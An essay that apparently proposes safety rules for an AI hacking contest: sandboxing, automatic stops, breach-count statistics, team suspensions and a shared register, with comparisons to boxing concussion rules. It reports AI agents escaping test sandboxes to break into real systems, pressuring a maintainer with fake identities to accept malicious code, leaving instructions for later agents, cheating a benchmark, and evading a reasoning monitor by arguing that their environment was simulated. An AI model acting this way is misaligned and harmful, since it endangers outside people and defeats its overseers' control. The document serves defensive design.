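In August 2024, the hacking convention DEF CON held its second generative AI red-team event, which paid for evidence that a language model behaved worse than its documentation stated. CSET published an account by the entrant who won best single submission. That entrant's first bounty was for getting the model to explain how to carry out a biological attack, but the winning submission got it to give legal advice about laws that don't exist. This was harmless to test, and it led the organisers to add a warning to the documentation. On the second day the organisers added a harder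 tier and began requiring submissions in English, because the judges had trouble grading other languages. Changing the rules midway may have been unfair to some entrants, but it put nobody in danger.

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, was closer to the example contest. Teams built systems that found and repaired flaws in real open-source software. *SoK* (2026) reports that the semifinal cut 42 teams to seven and exposed two design faults. One was that a team had to demonstrate a flaw to get credit for repairing it, which penalised systems that were good at repairs but poor at finding flaws. The organisers fixed this before the final. They also held three unscored rounds beforehand, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), a competing team's report.

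During the rounds, the systems could use the internet only to reach commercial AI models that the organisers had approved and other necessary resources. *ATLANTIS* presents this isolation as a way to keep the competition fair, but isolation also makes it harder for a system to escape. The semifinal used a more restricted environment than the final, in which each team had a budget and managed its own cloud computers. This gave teams more freedom but made the organisers more dependent on each team's security. The organiser of a contest that rewards attacks should keep control of the machines.

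### Agents that left their tests

The best-documented breaches come from tests by AI developers and a government institute. These tests used the same kind of hacking tasks as many contests.

OpenAI had weeks of warning before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Agents first reached the internet on 26 May 2026, and one of the company's teams noticed unauthorised access late that month. The leaders who dealt with an outage in early July did not know how significant this was. Staff repaired the affected software and restarted the tests, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet. OpenAI monitored its models' reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

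Anthropic then reviewed its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a partner's test environment was connected to it by mistake. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first signs. Anthropic (2026) later disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

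AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a single test in July 2026 with a much higher rate, in which agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. One agent used fake identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, but AISI's general security monitoring did not raise an alert until 28 July. AISI then ended every run within an hour.

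At Anthropic's rate, the example contest would have about a 16% chance of at least one such run in 4,000. At AISI's rate, it would have about 328 on average. Neither figure is a forecast, because the models and tasks differed. AISI's open internet connection probably explains much of the gap.

### Controls on each run

Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. The example contest should put each copy of the software inside a second isolated environment, so an agent has to get through two barriers to reach the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends that the only outside connection go to the AI model itself, with the access keys stored outside the environment. Staff should check this before every run. Before the contest, they should also have an agent try to escape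 under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.

The agent's instructions should state the limits too. Anthropic advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". In its incidents, the prompts contained the second kind of statement, and some models treated the real systems they found as part of the simulation.

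Impossible tasks seem to make breaches more likely. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Faulty instructions also led some of AISI's agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, although others broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. The organiser should solve every task by the intended route before the contest and let agents give up without a penalty.

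Limits on time and spending give an agent less opportunity to do harm. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and agents using unusually large amounts of reasoning drove OpenAI's incident. In the example contest, a team making four consecutive runs a day has at most six hours for each. The organiser should also cap spending per run, or a rich team could buy far more attempts in the same six hours. These limits will penalise some slow, careful agents and won't stop one that breaks out in the first hour.

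Security restrictions can also make agents perform worse. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that agents without administrator rights in one hacking contest seemed to have trouble with certain tools, though they could still score highly. All teams should face the same restrictions and have practice runs to adapt to them.

The organiser should record network traffic on a machine that the agents can't reach, and keep the records of all runs in one place. Anthropic at first missed its fourth incident because it had overlooked a set of transcripts in its search.

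People can't watch everything live. The example contest could have 40 agents running at any hour of the day, so software has to watch them, block a forbidden action before it happens, end the run and call a person, as Anthropic's new monitor does. In a small event, judges can read each entry. The Misalignment Bounty, a 2025 contest for examples of AI agents pursuing unintended goals, received 295 submissions and gave awards to nine (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025).

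In Anthropic's later tests, its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in its incidents. A separate monitor that reviewed models' reasoning afterwards would have missed one incident, because the model had argued convincingly that its environment was simulated. The organiser should therefore also have a simple alarm that goes off whenever an agent contacts a forbidden address, whatever reason the agent gives.

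### Who can stop the event

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI training run continued for two and a half hours after a monitor raised a top-priority alert. Crosley (2026) quotes the company's report in *OpenAI's Agent Broke Into Hugging Face to Cheat a Benchmark*. An agent had reached a public chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions. The alert came at 10:02, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which left staff confused about whether they should stop it. It ended at 12:34.

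Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had announced that staff should pause any activity that triggered one of its most severe alerts unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. A contest can be stricter because a pause disrupts so little. The software should stop the run at once, before staff investigate. The organiser should test the automatic stop before the contest and at the start of each day by triggering it on a harmless run.

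One named person on each shift should be able to stop the whole event without asking anyone, as a boxing referee can end a fight without consulting the promoter. That person should not be the contest's director, whose reputation and future sponsorship may depend on the event finishing. Another institution could supply these people for a fee that doesn't depend on the event finishing. Staff and entrants should be able to contact the person on duty directly, so that a warning like the one OpenAI's team had in May doesn't get lost.

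An outsider who loses nothing by stopping the event might stop it too readily. The organiser can limit the disruption by adding lost time to the end of the contest. A few unnecessary pauses would be acceptable in exchange for having someone who will act even in the middle of the night.

### Stopping a run, a team or everything

A break-in should have more serious consequences than a blocked connection. In the example contest, a breach would be minor if an agent gets out of its copy but the outer barrier holds. It would be severe if an agent reaches a system outside the contest, or if anyone shares or uses a working attack on current software.

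| What staff find | What they stop |
|---|---|
| An agent attempts a forbidden connection and the isolation blocks it | That run |
| A minor breach | That run, and the team's entry after its third minor breach |
| A team hides a breach | That team's entry |
| A team hands over an attack that works on current software | All runs, until staff have withdrawn that program from the contest |
| Four minor breaches in the first five days, or nine in total | The whole event |
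| One severe breach | The whole event |

One severe breach is enough to stop the event because it might already have harmed someone. If an agent reaches an outside system, both barriers have failed, and the other agents may find the same way out.

Stopping at the first minor breach would be impractical. A contest of 4,000 runs would almost never finish, even if only one run in 1,000 had a minor breach. The organiser can tolerate that rate only if the outer barrier fails no more than about once in every 400 minor breaches, which would keep the chance of an escape to the internet below 1% over the whole contest. The two barriers should also use different software, because a single flaw might otherwise defeat both.

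### Why the organiser should fix the count in advance

Researchers running clinical trials have long had to decide whether to stop a trial while results are still coming in. If a drug has no effect and they test for a benefit once, at the end, using the usual 5% threshold, they have a 5% chance of finding one by luck. If they test at five evenly spaced points and can stop at any of them, the chance rises to about 14%. They therefore decide beforehand when to look at the results and how strong the evidence must be each time.

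Large trials often also have an independent committee that sees the results for each treatment group, which the sponsor does not see. The committee can recommend stopping the trial, and usually requires stronger evidence to do so for benefit than for harm.

A contest organiser is more likely to be tempted to continue than to stop early. If nine minor breaches are enough to stop the contest, and the ninth comes two days before the end, when sponsors are already travelling to the prize ceremony, the organiser will easily find a reason not to count one of them. The organiser should therefore publish the limit and the definition of a minor breach before entries open.

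An organiser with money at stake may not interpret the evidence fairly, even if some statisticians are right that it means the same thing however often someone has looked at it. No rule can anticipate every danger, so the person on duty should be free to stop the event for a reason that the rules don't mention, but not to keep it going after the count has reached its limit.

### How many minor breaches to allow

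Before the contest, the organiser might do 300 trial runs and see no breaches. That doesn't show that the rate is zero. The highest true rate $p$ that would still have a 5% chance of producing 300 clean runs satisfies

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05$$

which gives $p \approx 3/300$, or about 1%. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three: after $n$ trials without an event, the upper 95% limit on its rate is about $3/n$. A rate of 1% would mean 40 breaches in 4,000 runs.

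The teams' practice runs add some evidence. Forty teams do 20 runs each, and if all 800 were clean, the upper limit on the breach rate would fall to about 0.37%, or 15 breaches in the contest. But the organiser excludes any team whose agent takes the forbidden way out during practice, so the remaining teams have clean records partly because of that selection. To support a rate below one in 1,000 with the same confidence, the organiser would need about 3,000 clean runs. The contest therefore has to begin before anyone knows whether its breach rate is acceptable, and the organiser has to use the stopping count to catch a rate that is too high.

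At the tolerated rate of one minor breach per 1,000 runs, the organiser should expect four in the contest. If breaches are independent, the chance of reaching a stopping count $k$ by bad luck alone is approximately

$$P(X \ge k) = 1 - \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{e^{-4}\,4^i}{i!}$$

This is the false-alarm chance. The table compares it with the chance of stopping when the true rate is higher.

| Stop at breach number | False alarm at 1 per 1,000 | Stops at 2 per 1,000 | Stops at 3 per 1,000 | Average days to stop at 10 per 1,000 |
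|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 21.5% | 81% | 98% | 3.8 |
| 8 | 5.1% | 55% | 91% | 5.0 |
| 9 | 2.1% | 41% | 85% | 5.6 |
| 10 | 0.8% | 28% | 76% | 6.3 |

A limit of nine is reasonable if an unnecessary stop would be expensive. It would miss a doubling of the tolerated rate more than half the time, so an organiser with less confidence in the outer barrier should choose eight or six. Unlike repeated tests in a drug trial, checking this count after every run doesn't increase the chance of a false alarm, because the count never falls and the 2.1% already covers the whole contest.

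If the true rate were 10 per 1,000, the organiser would still wait more than five days on average for the ninth breach. A second rule could stop the event if four breaches occur in the first five days, a period in which the tolerated rate would produce 0.8 breaches on average. That rule has about a 0.9% chance of a false alarm and a 96% chance of catching a rate of 10 per 1,000. Together the two rules have at most a 3% chance of stopping an event whose rate is acceptable. The organiser has to include the early rule in the calculation from the start, since each rule added later would raise the false-alarm chance.

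The same arithmetic explains why the organiser removes a team after its third minor breach rather than its second. At the tolerated rate, a team would average 0.1 breaches in its 100 runs. If the organiser removed teams after two breaches, there would be about a 17% chance of removing at least one of the 40 teams through bad luck. Waiting for a third breach reduces that chance to about 0.6%.

Breaches may not be independent. One fault in the isolation could let ten agents out in an afternoon, exceeding the event's breach limit even though every team had behaved well. The organiser should still stop the event, because the environment is unsafe, but should not count those breaches against the teams.

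### False alarms and deliberate ones

A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs would stop about 40 of them during the contest. At the tolerated rate there would be only about four minor breaches, so staff would see roughly ten false alarms for each real one and might start to ignore the alarms. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed real problems in its training environments as false positives, which left flawed environments in use too long.

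The organiser can reduce this danger by requiring a second person to agree before anyone dismisses an alarm. A team whose run stops by mistake gets another run, and only confirmed breaches count towards stopping the event. Forty repeated runs would lengthen the contest by about 1%, a small delay in return for being able to stop a run before investigating the alarm.

A team in the lead might want the event to end early, but it couldn't end it through its own minor breaches. It would have to leave after its third, which is below the early limit of four, and at least two other teams would have to commit breaches before the total reached nine. A false report wouldn't help either, because the contest would resume with everyone's remaining runs intact.

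A severe breach is a bigger problem, because one is enough to end the event. Suppose that after a permanent stop, the organiser pays out prize money in proportion to how much of the contest was completed. With a $100,000 first prize and a stop on day 10 of 25, the leader would get $40,000. A leader with a 60% chance of winning would do better to continue, since that chance is worth $60,000. But on day 20, the same leader would get $80,000 from a stop and might welcome one.

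The organiser should pay nothing to a team that caused a breach, and should hold all prize money until staff have checked the logs, including for signs that one team provoked another's agent. In AISI's test, an agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions that later agents found and used. A team could do the same on purpose if runs weren't isolated from one another.

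If a stop cancelled all prizes, the leader would have no motive to force one, but every team would have a reason to keep quiet about a severe breach. Partial payment is better, even though it leaves the leader some temptation to force a stop late in the contest.

### Starting again after a stop

After a severe breach, the organiser should first cut off the agents, preserve their machines as evidence and warn anyone the agents may have harmed. Victims may not know they were attacked, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic notified them three days after identifying the incidents. That would be too slow for a contest whose agents may have stolen passwords.

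OpenAI's experience in July shows the danger of restarting as soon as the obvious fault is fixed. Staff had repaired the software, but the people in charge did not yet understand how the agents had been using it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a more cautious approach. The company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it took unwanted actions, used those failures to design new tests and monitoring, and then restored access only in part.

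The example contest should restart only when staff can explain how the breach happened and the same agent has failed to repeat it in a sealed copy of the repaired environment. The person who can stop the event should also have to approve the restart. If that takes more than seven days, the organiser should end the event, since a longer wait would put more pressure on staff to declare the problem solved.

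## Suspending entrants after an incident, and what boxing shows

When an agent gets out of its isolated copy in the example contest, staff stop the run and void its points. But the team has four more runs the next day, and whatever made the agent break out is probably still there. Boxing authorities face a similar problem after a knockout, so they bar the boxer from fighting for a set period and require a doctor's approval before the next bout. These rules are decades old, but there is little evidence of how many lives they have saved.

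### How boxing removes a fighter

In Olympic-style boxing, if a boxer shows signs of altered consciousness, the referee stops the bout or calls the ringside doctor to the corner for an opinion. The *Medical Handbook* (2025) of World Boxing, an international federation, gives the doctor about a minute to check the boxer's balance, pupils and speech. That is too short for a proper examination, so any suspicion of concussion is enough to end the bout. The doctor must not let the boxer's cornermen influence the decision.

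After a knockout, doctors examine the boxer immediately and again 20 to 30 minutes later. They should send anyone who lost consciousness for a brain scan, even if the boxer seems well. The ringside doctor then writes a suspension in the boxer's record book, which officials check before the next competition.

| What happened | Minimum suspension |
|---|---|
| Knockout from a blow to the head, or a stoppage for heavy blows to the head, without loss of consciousness | 30 days |
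| Loss of consciousness for less than a minute | 90 days |
| Two knockouts or head stoppages within three months, without loss of consciousness | 90 days after the second |
| Three knockouts or head stoppages within 12 months | One year after the third |

The handbook does not specify a suspension period for a boxer who is unconscious for longer than a minute. Doctors can also recommend a 30-day suspension for a boxer who took many blows in a hard defeat but was not knocked out. The rules cover head injuries outside competition too, such as those from training or a car accident. A suspended boxer may not spar, and can return only when a doctor declares the boxer fit, if possible after a specialist examination and a brain scan.

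Professional boxing has no standard suspension periods, because each US state and many countries have their own commissions. New York's commission introduced a 30-day break after a knockout. Medical checks vary even more. *Fatal Four-Way* (2026) reports that New York requires a brain scan for a licence, Florida requires one only from the age of 40, and Texas and Alabama don't require one at any age. A boxer with an injury that only a scan would reveal could therefore be refused a licence in New York and get one in Texas.

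### Whether deaths produced the rules

New York's 30-day break followed the death of the boxer George Flores in 1951 and a resulting lawsuit against the state that lasted until 1959. The court ruled that the state was not responsible for ringside doctors' decisions, but Svinth (2011) writes in *Death Under the Spotlight* that the case contributed directly to the new rule.

Between 1984 and 1986, American amateur boxing introduced compulsory suspensions after visible brain injuries, according to *Study on Health, Safety, and Equipment Standards for Boxing* (1998), a report to Congress by NIOSH, a government institute for workplace safety. By 1987 the suspensions lasted one month after a first knockout, three months after a second and a year after a third. World Boxing's current periods for repeated knockouts are almost the same. The report does not trace the American suspensions to any particular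 death.

Boxing's best-known reform shortened fights. In November 1982 the Korean boxer Duk Koo Kim lost consciousness minutes after the referee stopped his fight in the 14th round, and later died. The following year the World Boxing Council (WBC), one of the bodies that award professional titles, cut its bouts from 15 rounds to 12. According to *The spectrum of acute and chronic consequences of neurotrauma* (Da Broi, Al Awadhi and colleagues, 2023), the WBC cited a study conducted with its medical advisers, which found that the worst injuries occurred in rounds 13 to 15.

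Svinth (2007) suspects a commercial reason for the cut from 15 rounds to 12, because shorter fights suit hour-long television slots. Twelve rounds take 47 minutes including breaks, while 15 take 59. Of the 744 professional deaths since 1890 for which he knew the final round, only 33 came in rounds 13 to 15. Few fights went that far, so the figure doesn't show that those rounds were safe. Kim's death almost certainly determined when the change came, even if television made it easier to accept.

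Congress passed the US Professional Boxing Safety Act of 1996 for a different reason. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Regulation of Professional Boxing in the United States*, the Act followed hearings on the state of the sport and was meant to address uneven health and safety standards. The main problem was that boxers evaded existing suspensions. Boxers often moved between states, and NIOSH found that some fought under different names and that commissions shared only fragments of medical information. In 2004 Muhammad Ali told a House subcommittee that the identity card introduced by the Act had stopped boxers from "getting knocked out one night" and fighting in another state the next.

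Under the Act, a state commission can't let a boxer fight while another state has suspended that boxer for certain reasons, such as a recent knockout. If the suspension was for another reason, the commission can allow the fight after notifying and consulting the state that imposed it, according to OpenJurist's *15 USC 6306*. The boxer can also appeal to the Association of Boxing Commissions, for example by arguing that the suspension had an improper purpose.

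Japanese boxing officials tightened safety rules within days of two deaths. Shigetoshi Kotari and Hiromasa Urakawa, both 28, suffered fatal brain injuries in separate fights at the same Tokyo event on 2 August 2025. The Star's *Japan boxing to adopt stricter safety rules after deaths of two fighters* (2025) reports that by 12 August officials had announced urine tests for dehydration, stricter rules on rapid weight loss, ambulances at every event and limits on sparring before a fight. They had also cut some regional title fights from 12 rounds to 10.

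The deaths prompted these measures, but officials chose them before anyone had established the causes. Dawn's *Attack and never give up* (2025) reports that there was still no clear explanation on 28 August. Kotari had fought 12 rounds, so a shorter bout might have helped him. WBC's *Japan Boxing Commission Implements New Safety Measures* reports that Urakawa lost by knockout in the eighth round. A ten-round limit would not have prevented that. None of the reported measures changed the suspension after a knockout.

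The organiser of an AI competition will also feel pressure to act visibly after a breach. Emergency rules are reasonable while nobody knows the cause, but each should have an expiry date, so the organiser has to justify keeping it once the investigation is over.

### What happened to the number of deaths

*Mortality resulting from head injury in professional boxing* (Baird, Newman and colleagues, 2010) examined 339 deaths between 1950 and 2007. It relied mainly on the Velazquez Collection, a list of boxing deaths that an opponent of the sport began in the 1940s and Svinth later took over. About 64% of the deaths followed a knockout, and another 15% followed a technical knockout, in which the referee stops the fight.

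Deaths fell significantly after 1983, but Baird and colleagues found no evidence linking the fall to the cut to 12 rounds. They suggested that the fall came from shorter careers, fewer fights, and better medical supervision and safety rules. Suspensions would be only one of these safety measures, and the researchers did not test the effect of suspensions separately.

Svinth's yearly totals, which also include amateurs and deaths in training, suggest that much of the fall came before Kim's death. The collection lists 148 deaths in the 1950s and 97 in the 1970s. The totals for 1973–1982 and 1983–1992 are close, at 92 and 86. The totals depend on how thoroughly people have searched old newspapers. Between the 2007 and 2011 versions of the collection, the figure for the 1980s rose from 67 to 83.

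Clausen, McCrory and Anderson (2005) studied professional boxers in Britain and Australia and found that the average career had shrunk since the 1930s from 19 years to five, and from 336 bouts to 13. A boxer who fights 13 times has far fewer chances to get hurt, and accumulates less damage, than one who fights 336 times. Better surgery could also reduce deaths without preventing injuries, since a surgeon who relieves pressure on the brain in time may save a boxer who would once have died.

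Australia's record is equally hard to interpret. Alevras, Fuller and colleagues (2022), in *Boxing-related fatalities in Australia*, searched news archives for deaths between 1832 and 2020. Da Broi and colleagues report that the search found 122 deaths among professionals and 40 among amateurs. Only 11 of the total came after governments began regulating the sport in the mid-1970s. Macquarie University's *Repeated head trauma is a deadly knockout for boxing* treats those 11 as evidence that the rules are inadequate or that officials don't apply them properly.

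Without knowing how many bouts took place, we can't safely draw that conclusion from the 11 deaths, or the opposite one, that regulation worked. Svinth counts 28 Australian deaths in the 1930s and seven in the 1960s, so most of the fall came before regulation. He links many of the earlier deaths to a chain of stadiums owned by a gambling boss, where the rule was "Box on". This suggests that stopping fights sooner may help, but it isn't evidence for suspending boxers afterwards.

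Records from Olympic-style tournaments are better data because they include the bouts in which nobody got hurt. Across 29,357 bouts between 1952 and 2011, several rule changes coincided with fewer knockouts. After head guards became compulsory in 1984, knockouts fell, but stoppages for blows to the head rose from 1.3% to 4.9%. Computer scoring began in 1992 and rewarded clean hits more than powerful ones. Knockouts then fell from 6.4% of bouts to 2.1%, but the share of bouts ending early, by knockout or referee's stoppage, did not change.

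The head guards may have encouraged boxers to take more blows, or referees may have been stopping fights before a knockout could happen. The organiser of an AI competition could misread its figures in the same way. If escapes fall but blocked attempts rise, the monitoring may have improved without the agents becoming any safer. The boxing results also don't include deaths, and none of the rule changes compared involved suspensions.

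None of these studies isolates the effect of suspensions, and deaths are so rare that a study using them to measure it would have to be very large. Combat Sports Law's *One in 5,000 Pro Boxing Bouts End in Death by Brain Injury* (2022) summarises a count of 84 deaths in 428,904 professional bouts from 2000 to 2019. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rule that halved that rate, researchers would need about 240,000 bouts with the rule and another 240,000 without it, which is more than all the professional bouts in those two decades. Researchers could instead study concussions, which are much more common, or look only at fights soon after a knockout.

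There are still good medical reasons for a break. Da Broi and colleagues explain that the brain can have trouble using glucose for seven to ten days after a concussion, which leaves it less able to cope with another blow. In rare cases, a second injury before the first has healed can cause fatal swelling. A 30-day suspension lasts well beyond those seven to ten days.

Suspensions can only protect boxers who have already been hurt. Of the 340 deaths for which Svinth could give a mechanism, he attributed 39 (11%) to a prior injury. The classification is rough and many earlier injuries probably went unrecorded, but the figure suggests that even perfect suspensions would not have prevented most of the deaths. Similarly, the organiser of an AI competition can't rely on suspensions to prevent a first escape.

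### Whether to suspend the team, the model or the method

A 30-day suspension can give a boxer's brain time to heal, but it doesn't change an AI model unless someone repairs it. Suspensions in an AI contest therefore serve to keep an unsafe agent out until it has been repaired, and to penalize the team enough to deter carelessness. These two purposes can require different suspensions, because something that several teams share may have caused the breach.

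Suppose 12 of the 40 teams use the same underlying model, and one team's agent escapes its copy of the test environment. Suspending the other 11 would be pointless if that team had told its agent to ignore restrictions, but leaving them running would be dangerous if the model itself tends to look for a way out when a task is difficult.

Staff can often find the cause by swapping parts in a sealed environment. They run the team's tools and instructions with a different model, and the original model with plain tools and instructions. If the agent gets out only when it uses the original model, the model is the likely cause. If it gets out with either model, the tools or instructions are the more likely cause. The fault may also occur only when both parts are used together, and then only that combination has to stay suspended.

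| Likely cause | What the organiser suspends | Who gets missed runs back |
|---|---|---|
| One team's tools or instructions | That team's agent | Nobody |
| The underlying model | Every agent that uses that version | Teams that had no breach |
| A method that works with several models | Every agent that uses the method | Teams that had no breach |
| Faulty isolation | No team, but all runs stop until staff repair it | Every team |

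A team that had a breach should serve its suspension even if the fault was in the model, because it chose the model and could have stopped the run. The other teams using that model have done nothing wrong. They could switch to another model, but they would first have to repeat the 20 practice runs.

Staff should pause all agents that use the same model as the agent under investigation until they finish investigating. The swaps should take about a day, because each run lasts up to six hours and staff can do many at once. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent's discovery spread within hours, so waiting for a firm answer could be worse than pausing 11 innocent teams for a day.

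World Boxing's rule about car accidents also has a parallel in AI competitions, since a model that broke out of a developer's own test is no safer than one that broke out during a contest. By that reasoning, the models involved in the 2026 incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute should all have needed clearance before entering a hacking competition. A test before entry is more practical than a long automatic ban, which would have removed many of the strongest entrants.

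### How long a suspension needs to be

In the example contest, a careful team loses eight runs, or 80 points, during a two-day suspension. If the organiser detects every breach, that is more than the 66-point penalty needed to deter risky runs that breach 5% of the time.

A suspension, unlike a fixed deduction, also scales with the team's strength. If recklessness raises a team's score by 40%, the penalty needed is worth 6.6 of that team's careful runs. The penalty for a weaker team that averages five points per run must therefore exceed 33 points, and the team loses 40 in a two-day suspension. If the organiser catches only half the breaches, the penalty needed rises to 14.6 runs, and the suspension should last four days.

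A suspension penalises a team only if it cannot make up the missed runs. If the team can do eight extra runs the following week, the suspension has no effect. The team also misses fewer runs if the whole event pauses for two days during its suspension, because the organiser adds those days to the end of the contest. The organiser should therefore count suspensions in scored runs rather than calendar days.

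A breach on the last day is harder to penalise, because the team may have only two runs left. The organiser can deduct the team's average score for each suspended run that would fall after the contest ends. In this example, a strong team would miss two runs and lose a further 60 points.

The suspension should replace the 70-point deduction for an escape that a team reports. A team that reported an escape during a 14-point run would then lose 94 points, rather than the 164 it would lose under both penalties. A team caught hiding an escape forfeits about 1,000 points, so reporting loses fewer points on average if the organiser would discover at least 9% of hidden escapes. If both penalties applied, the organiser would have to discover at least 16%. A team would still lose 70 points for a blocked attempt, which is close enough to the 94 points for a reported escape.

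A second minor breach could bring a four-day suspension, and a third already removes the team. A careful team that committed two breaches through bad luck would have reason to feel unfairly treated, but it could still finish the contest.

A severe breach may end the event, so that the team has no remaining runs to be suspended from. The organiser should then keep the agent out of later contests until it passes a test. If people on the team hid the breach, they should be suspended for at least a year, whichever model they use next. A junior member who didn't know should be free to join another team.

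### How to recognise a renamed model

A suspended boxer who gets a new record book must also show the old one. The book has a photograph so that officials can check whose it is. A team can rename its AI agent in seconds, and officials can't use a photograph to identify the agent.

If the team has the model's files, the organiser can calculate a cryptographic hash, a short code that is the same for every exact copy of a file. The organiser can use it to recognise a model that has only been renamed. But if the team changes even one of the model's billions of numbers, the hash will be completely different, while the model behaves as before.

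Many teams use a model on its developer's servers and never have its files. The organiser then needs the developer to confirm which version answered each request and to keep that version unchanged during the contest. A developer may not want to confirm that its newest model is a lightly altered copy of a suspended one. Without confirmation from the developer, the organiser should treat a model with a new name as possibly a copy of the suspended one.

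Staff can also compare the two models' behaviour by giving both the same few hundred questions and tasks, and checking for shared unusual mistakes as well as shared correct answers. A close match suggests a shared origin but doesn't prove it, because models trained on similar material can make similar mistakes. A team could also hide a shared origin by training its model to answer differently. The comparison is useful for deciding which entries to investigate, but it is too weak to justify disqualifying anyone.

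The better approach is to make teams declare their agent's underlying model, any further training and the main tools. A false declaration would carry the same penalty as hiding a breach. Any model derived from a suspended one would also be suspended until it passed the readmission test. A model that has really been repaired should pass within a day or two, so the suspension would be short, though developers might object that it treats a repaired model like the faulty one.

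The declaration needs a separate entry for safeguards. If Claude Mythos 5.2 broke out of a contest, a list of names alone would not show that Fable 5.2, a version of the same model with stronger safeguards, might have the same fault. But Fable's safeguards might prevent a breakout, and the organiser would have to test it to find out.

### What an entrant must show before returning

The death of mixed martial arts fighter Sho Sekihara shows why time away is a poor test of fitness to return. He had bleeding on the brain after a bout in May 2022 and nearly died, according to Inquisitr's *RIZIN fighter Sho Sekihara dies 3 weeks after brain injury* (2026). He returned to competition two years later. On 8 November 2026 he had another brain bleed in a fight for the Japanese promoter RIZIN, and he died three weeks later.

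Nobody has shown that the first injury contributed to his death, and RIZIN is setting up an investigation that will include outsiders. But his two-year break was twice as long as the longest suspension in World Boxing's table. The same handbook advises doctors to disqualify boxers with a history of significant bleeding inside the skull, however long ago it happened.

Boxing doctors have to rely heavily on judgment. NIOSH concluded in 1998 that no reliable test could identify boxers at risk of sudden death. Scans have improved since then, but a doctor still can't check whether a boxer's brain has recovered by subjecting it to another blow. AI organisers can run a similar test on a repaired agent by putting it back into a sealed copy of the situation in which it broke out, as many times as they like.

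Staff first need to make the unrepaired agent fail again, because if it also behaves well in the test, a clean result from the repaired agent doesn't show that the repair worked. They can then use the same calculation as for the trial runs before the contest, and require enough clean runs that an unrepaired agent would have less than a 5% chance of passing. If the unrepaired agent got out in 10% of the repeats, the repaired one needs 29 clean runs. At 5% it needs 59, and at 1% it needs 299. Staff can do dozens of runs at once in separate sealed copies, so the shorter tests fit easily into a two-day suspension. The organiser should pay for the tests, because otherwise a small team might have to withdraw over a fault that a rich team could afford to clear.

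Passing this test shows that the repair probably made a difference in one situation, but the agent may still be unsafe. A team might block only the route its agent used, leaving the agent just as inclined to look for another. The organiser should also ask for a written explanation of the cause and run the agent on several new tasks with different ways out. If staff can't reproduce the breach, the team should have to change the model or the tools it suspects, then repeat the full practice runs.

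Someone other than the team should decide whether the agent has passed. World Boxing doesn't let team doctors approve boxers from their own countries before a bout, but it lets a boxer's own doctor declare the boxer fit after a suspension. That exception is a weakness because a doctor who knows the boxer well may also know how badly the boxer wants to fight. An AI team can supply the explanation and the repaired agent, but the person who can stop the event should approve the agent's return.

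Organisers should permanently bar some model versions, such as one whose severe breach nobody can explain. A permanent ban would be harsh for a boxer, who has only one career, but developers replace their models every few months, and the next version can take the test.

### Who should keep a shared register

A suspension protects fewer people if the team can enter the same agent in another contest the next day. Boxing has had a similar problem, and one state official told Congress in 2004, "A concussion doesn't leave you just because you leave your State." Riddick Bowe, a former heavyweight champion, retired in 1996 after two brutal fights, with apparent neurological problems. Before his comeback in 2004, another official, in Nevada, said he didn't expect the state to license him. *Muhammad Ali Told Congress What Boxing Needed in 2004* (Goldberg, 2026) recounts that Bowe applied instead to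 a new tribal commission in Oklahoma, which gave him a licence.

The 1996 Act had not prevented this because it covers suspensions, and Bowe never gave Nevada the chance to turn him down. Ali and others supported a bill to create a central medical registry that commissions would consult when licensing boxers. The Senate passed it more than once, but the House never did, and Goldberg writes that the United States still has no such registry.

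To avoid that gap, AI organisers should include in their register agents that failed a safety test or left a contest during an investigation, as well as those under suspension. A failed test need not bar an agent elsewhere, but the next organiser should know about it. Each entry should list the underlying model, its safeguards and tools, the people on the team, the kind of breach and the test the agent must pass to end the suspension. The detailed account of how the agent got out should go only to organisers and to whoever can repair the fault, since other entrants could copy the method.

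Whoever keeps the register shouldn't have a financial interest in who competes. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 104-272* (1996), the text of the boxing Act, bars commission members and employees from taking money from anyone who arranges or promotes professional fights. A similar rule would exclude contest organisers and AI developers. Government institutes have the technical staff, but they also help run contests, and the UK's AI Security Institute would have had to record its own breach in July 2026. A university or a standards body would probably be a better choice. Every organiser would pay the same fee, no matter how many entrants that organiser suspends.

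The keeper should also be required to include everyone. *Boxing Commissions from Asia and the Middle East Hold Historic Summit* (2026) reports that several commissions at a meeting in Bangkok in August 2026 complained that BoxRec, an online database of fights, had left out many officially approved bouts. The commissions may have been partly defending their own standards, but anyone who relied on the database would miss a boxer's knockout in an unlisted bout. An AI register should accept reports from small contests too, and mark any that nobody has checked.

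Organisers might abuse a register by suspending a rival's favourite team for a trivial reason. To limit this, they should follow the Act in distinguishing between kinds of suspension, and honour one another's suspensions for safety but be free to ignore those for late fees or insults. A team should be able to appeal to people who work for neither organiser, and whoever keeps the register should remove the entry if the grounds were inadequate or had nothing to do with safety.

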